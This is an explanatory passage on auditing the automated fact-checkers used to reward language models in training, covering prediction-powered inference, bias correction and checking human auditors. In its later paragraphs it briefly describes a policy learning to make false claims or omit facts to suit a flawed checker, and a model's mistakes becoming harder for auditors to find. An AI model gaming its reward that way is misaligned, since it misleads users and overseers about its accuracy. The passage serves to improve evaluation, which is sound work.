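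Even a biased checker can produce an accurate overall error rate with the help of a small human sample. In prediction-powered inference, the program labels a large set of $N$ claims, and people also label a random sample of $n$. If $f$ is the program's verdict and $h$ the human one, each 1 for true and 0 for false, the estimated share of true claims is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(h_j-f_j)$$

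The second term measures the program's average bias and removes it. Suppose a checker accepts 60 percent of 10,000 claims. In a separate random sample of 400, people find that it wrongly rejected 12 percent of the claims and wrongly accepted 2 percent. The correction is +10 points, so the estimate is 70 percent, with a standard error of 1.9 points. The 400 human labels alone would give a standard error of 2.3 points, and matching the combined estimate's precision would take about 600. With a more accurate checker, fewer human labels would be needed for the same precision.

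*Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) tests this approach on biographies that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote of 524 computer scientists. The test estimates how often a biography is consistent with facts that researchers had already collected about the person.

The correction adjusts the average, not the individual labels. It can help a developer compare two checkpoints or decide when to stop training, but it won't fix a preference pair in which the checker rejected the true answer. To improve the training labels, the developer could estimate the bias separately for different kinds of claim. If the checker wrongly rejects a third of the sampled claims about obscure people, the developer can leave such claims out of the reward or send them to human checkers.

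Auditing the checker requires a random sample of both accepted and rejected claims, because errors in the two groups affect the policy differently. If the checker accepts false claims, the policy is rewarded for making them, and if it rejects true ones, the policy learns to leave facts out. Amatya and colleagues' audit found that VeriScore was much less reliable on the claims it rejected, which a single accuracy figure would have hidden.

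The auditors also need checking. When Min and colleagues examined 30 claims that their freelancers had marked as unsupported, they found that the freelancers were wrong about three and Wikipedia was wrong about another. Hidden test claims like those in Huang and colleagues' study can show how reliable each auditor is. Showing auditors the extracted claims in plain wording before the full answer may also help. A claim such as "Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize in 1903" reads the same whether the original sentence was confident or cautious, so it hides the tone that misled Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers.

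The developer should repeat the audit as training proceeds and give auditors the same sources and time per claim at each stage. Otherwise, a falling error rate could mean either that the model has become more accurate or that its mistakes have become harder to find in the time allowed.
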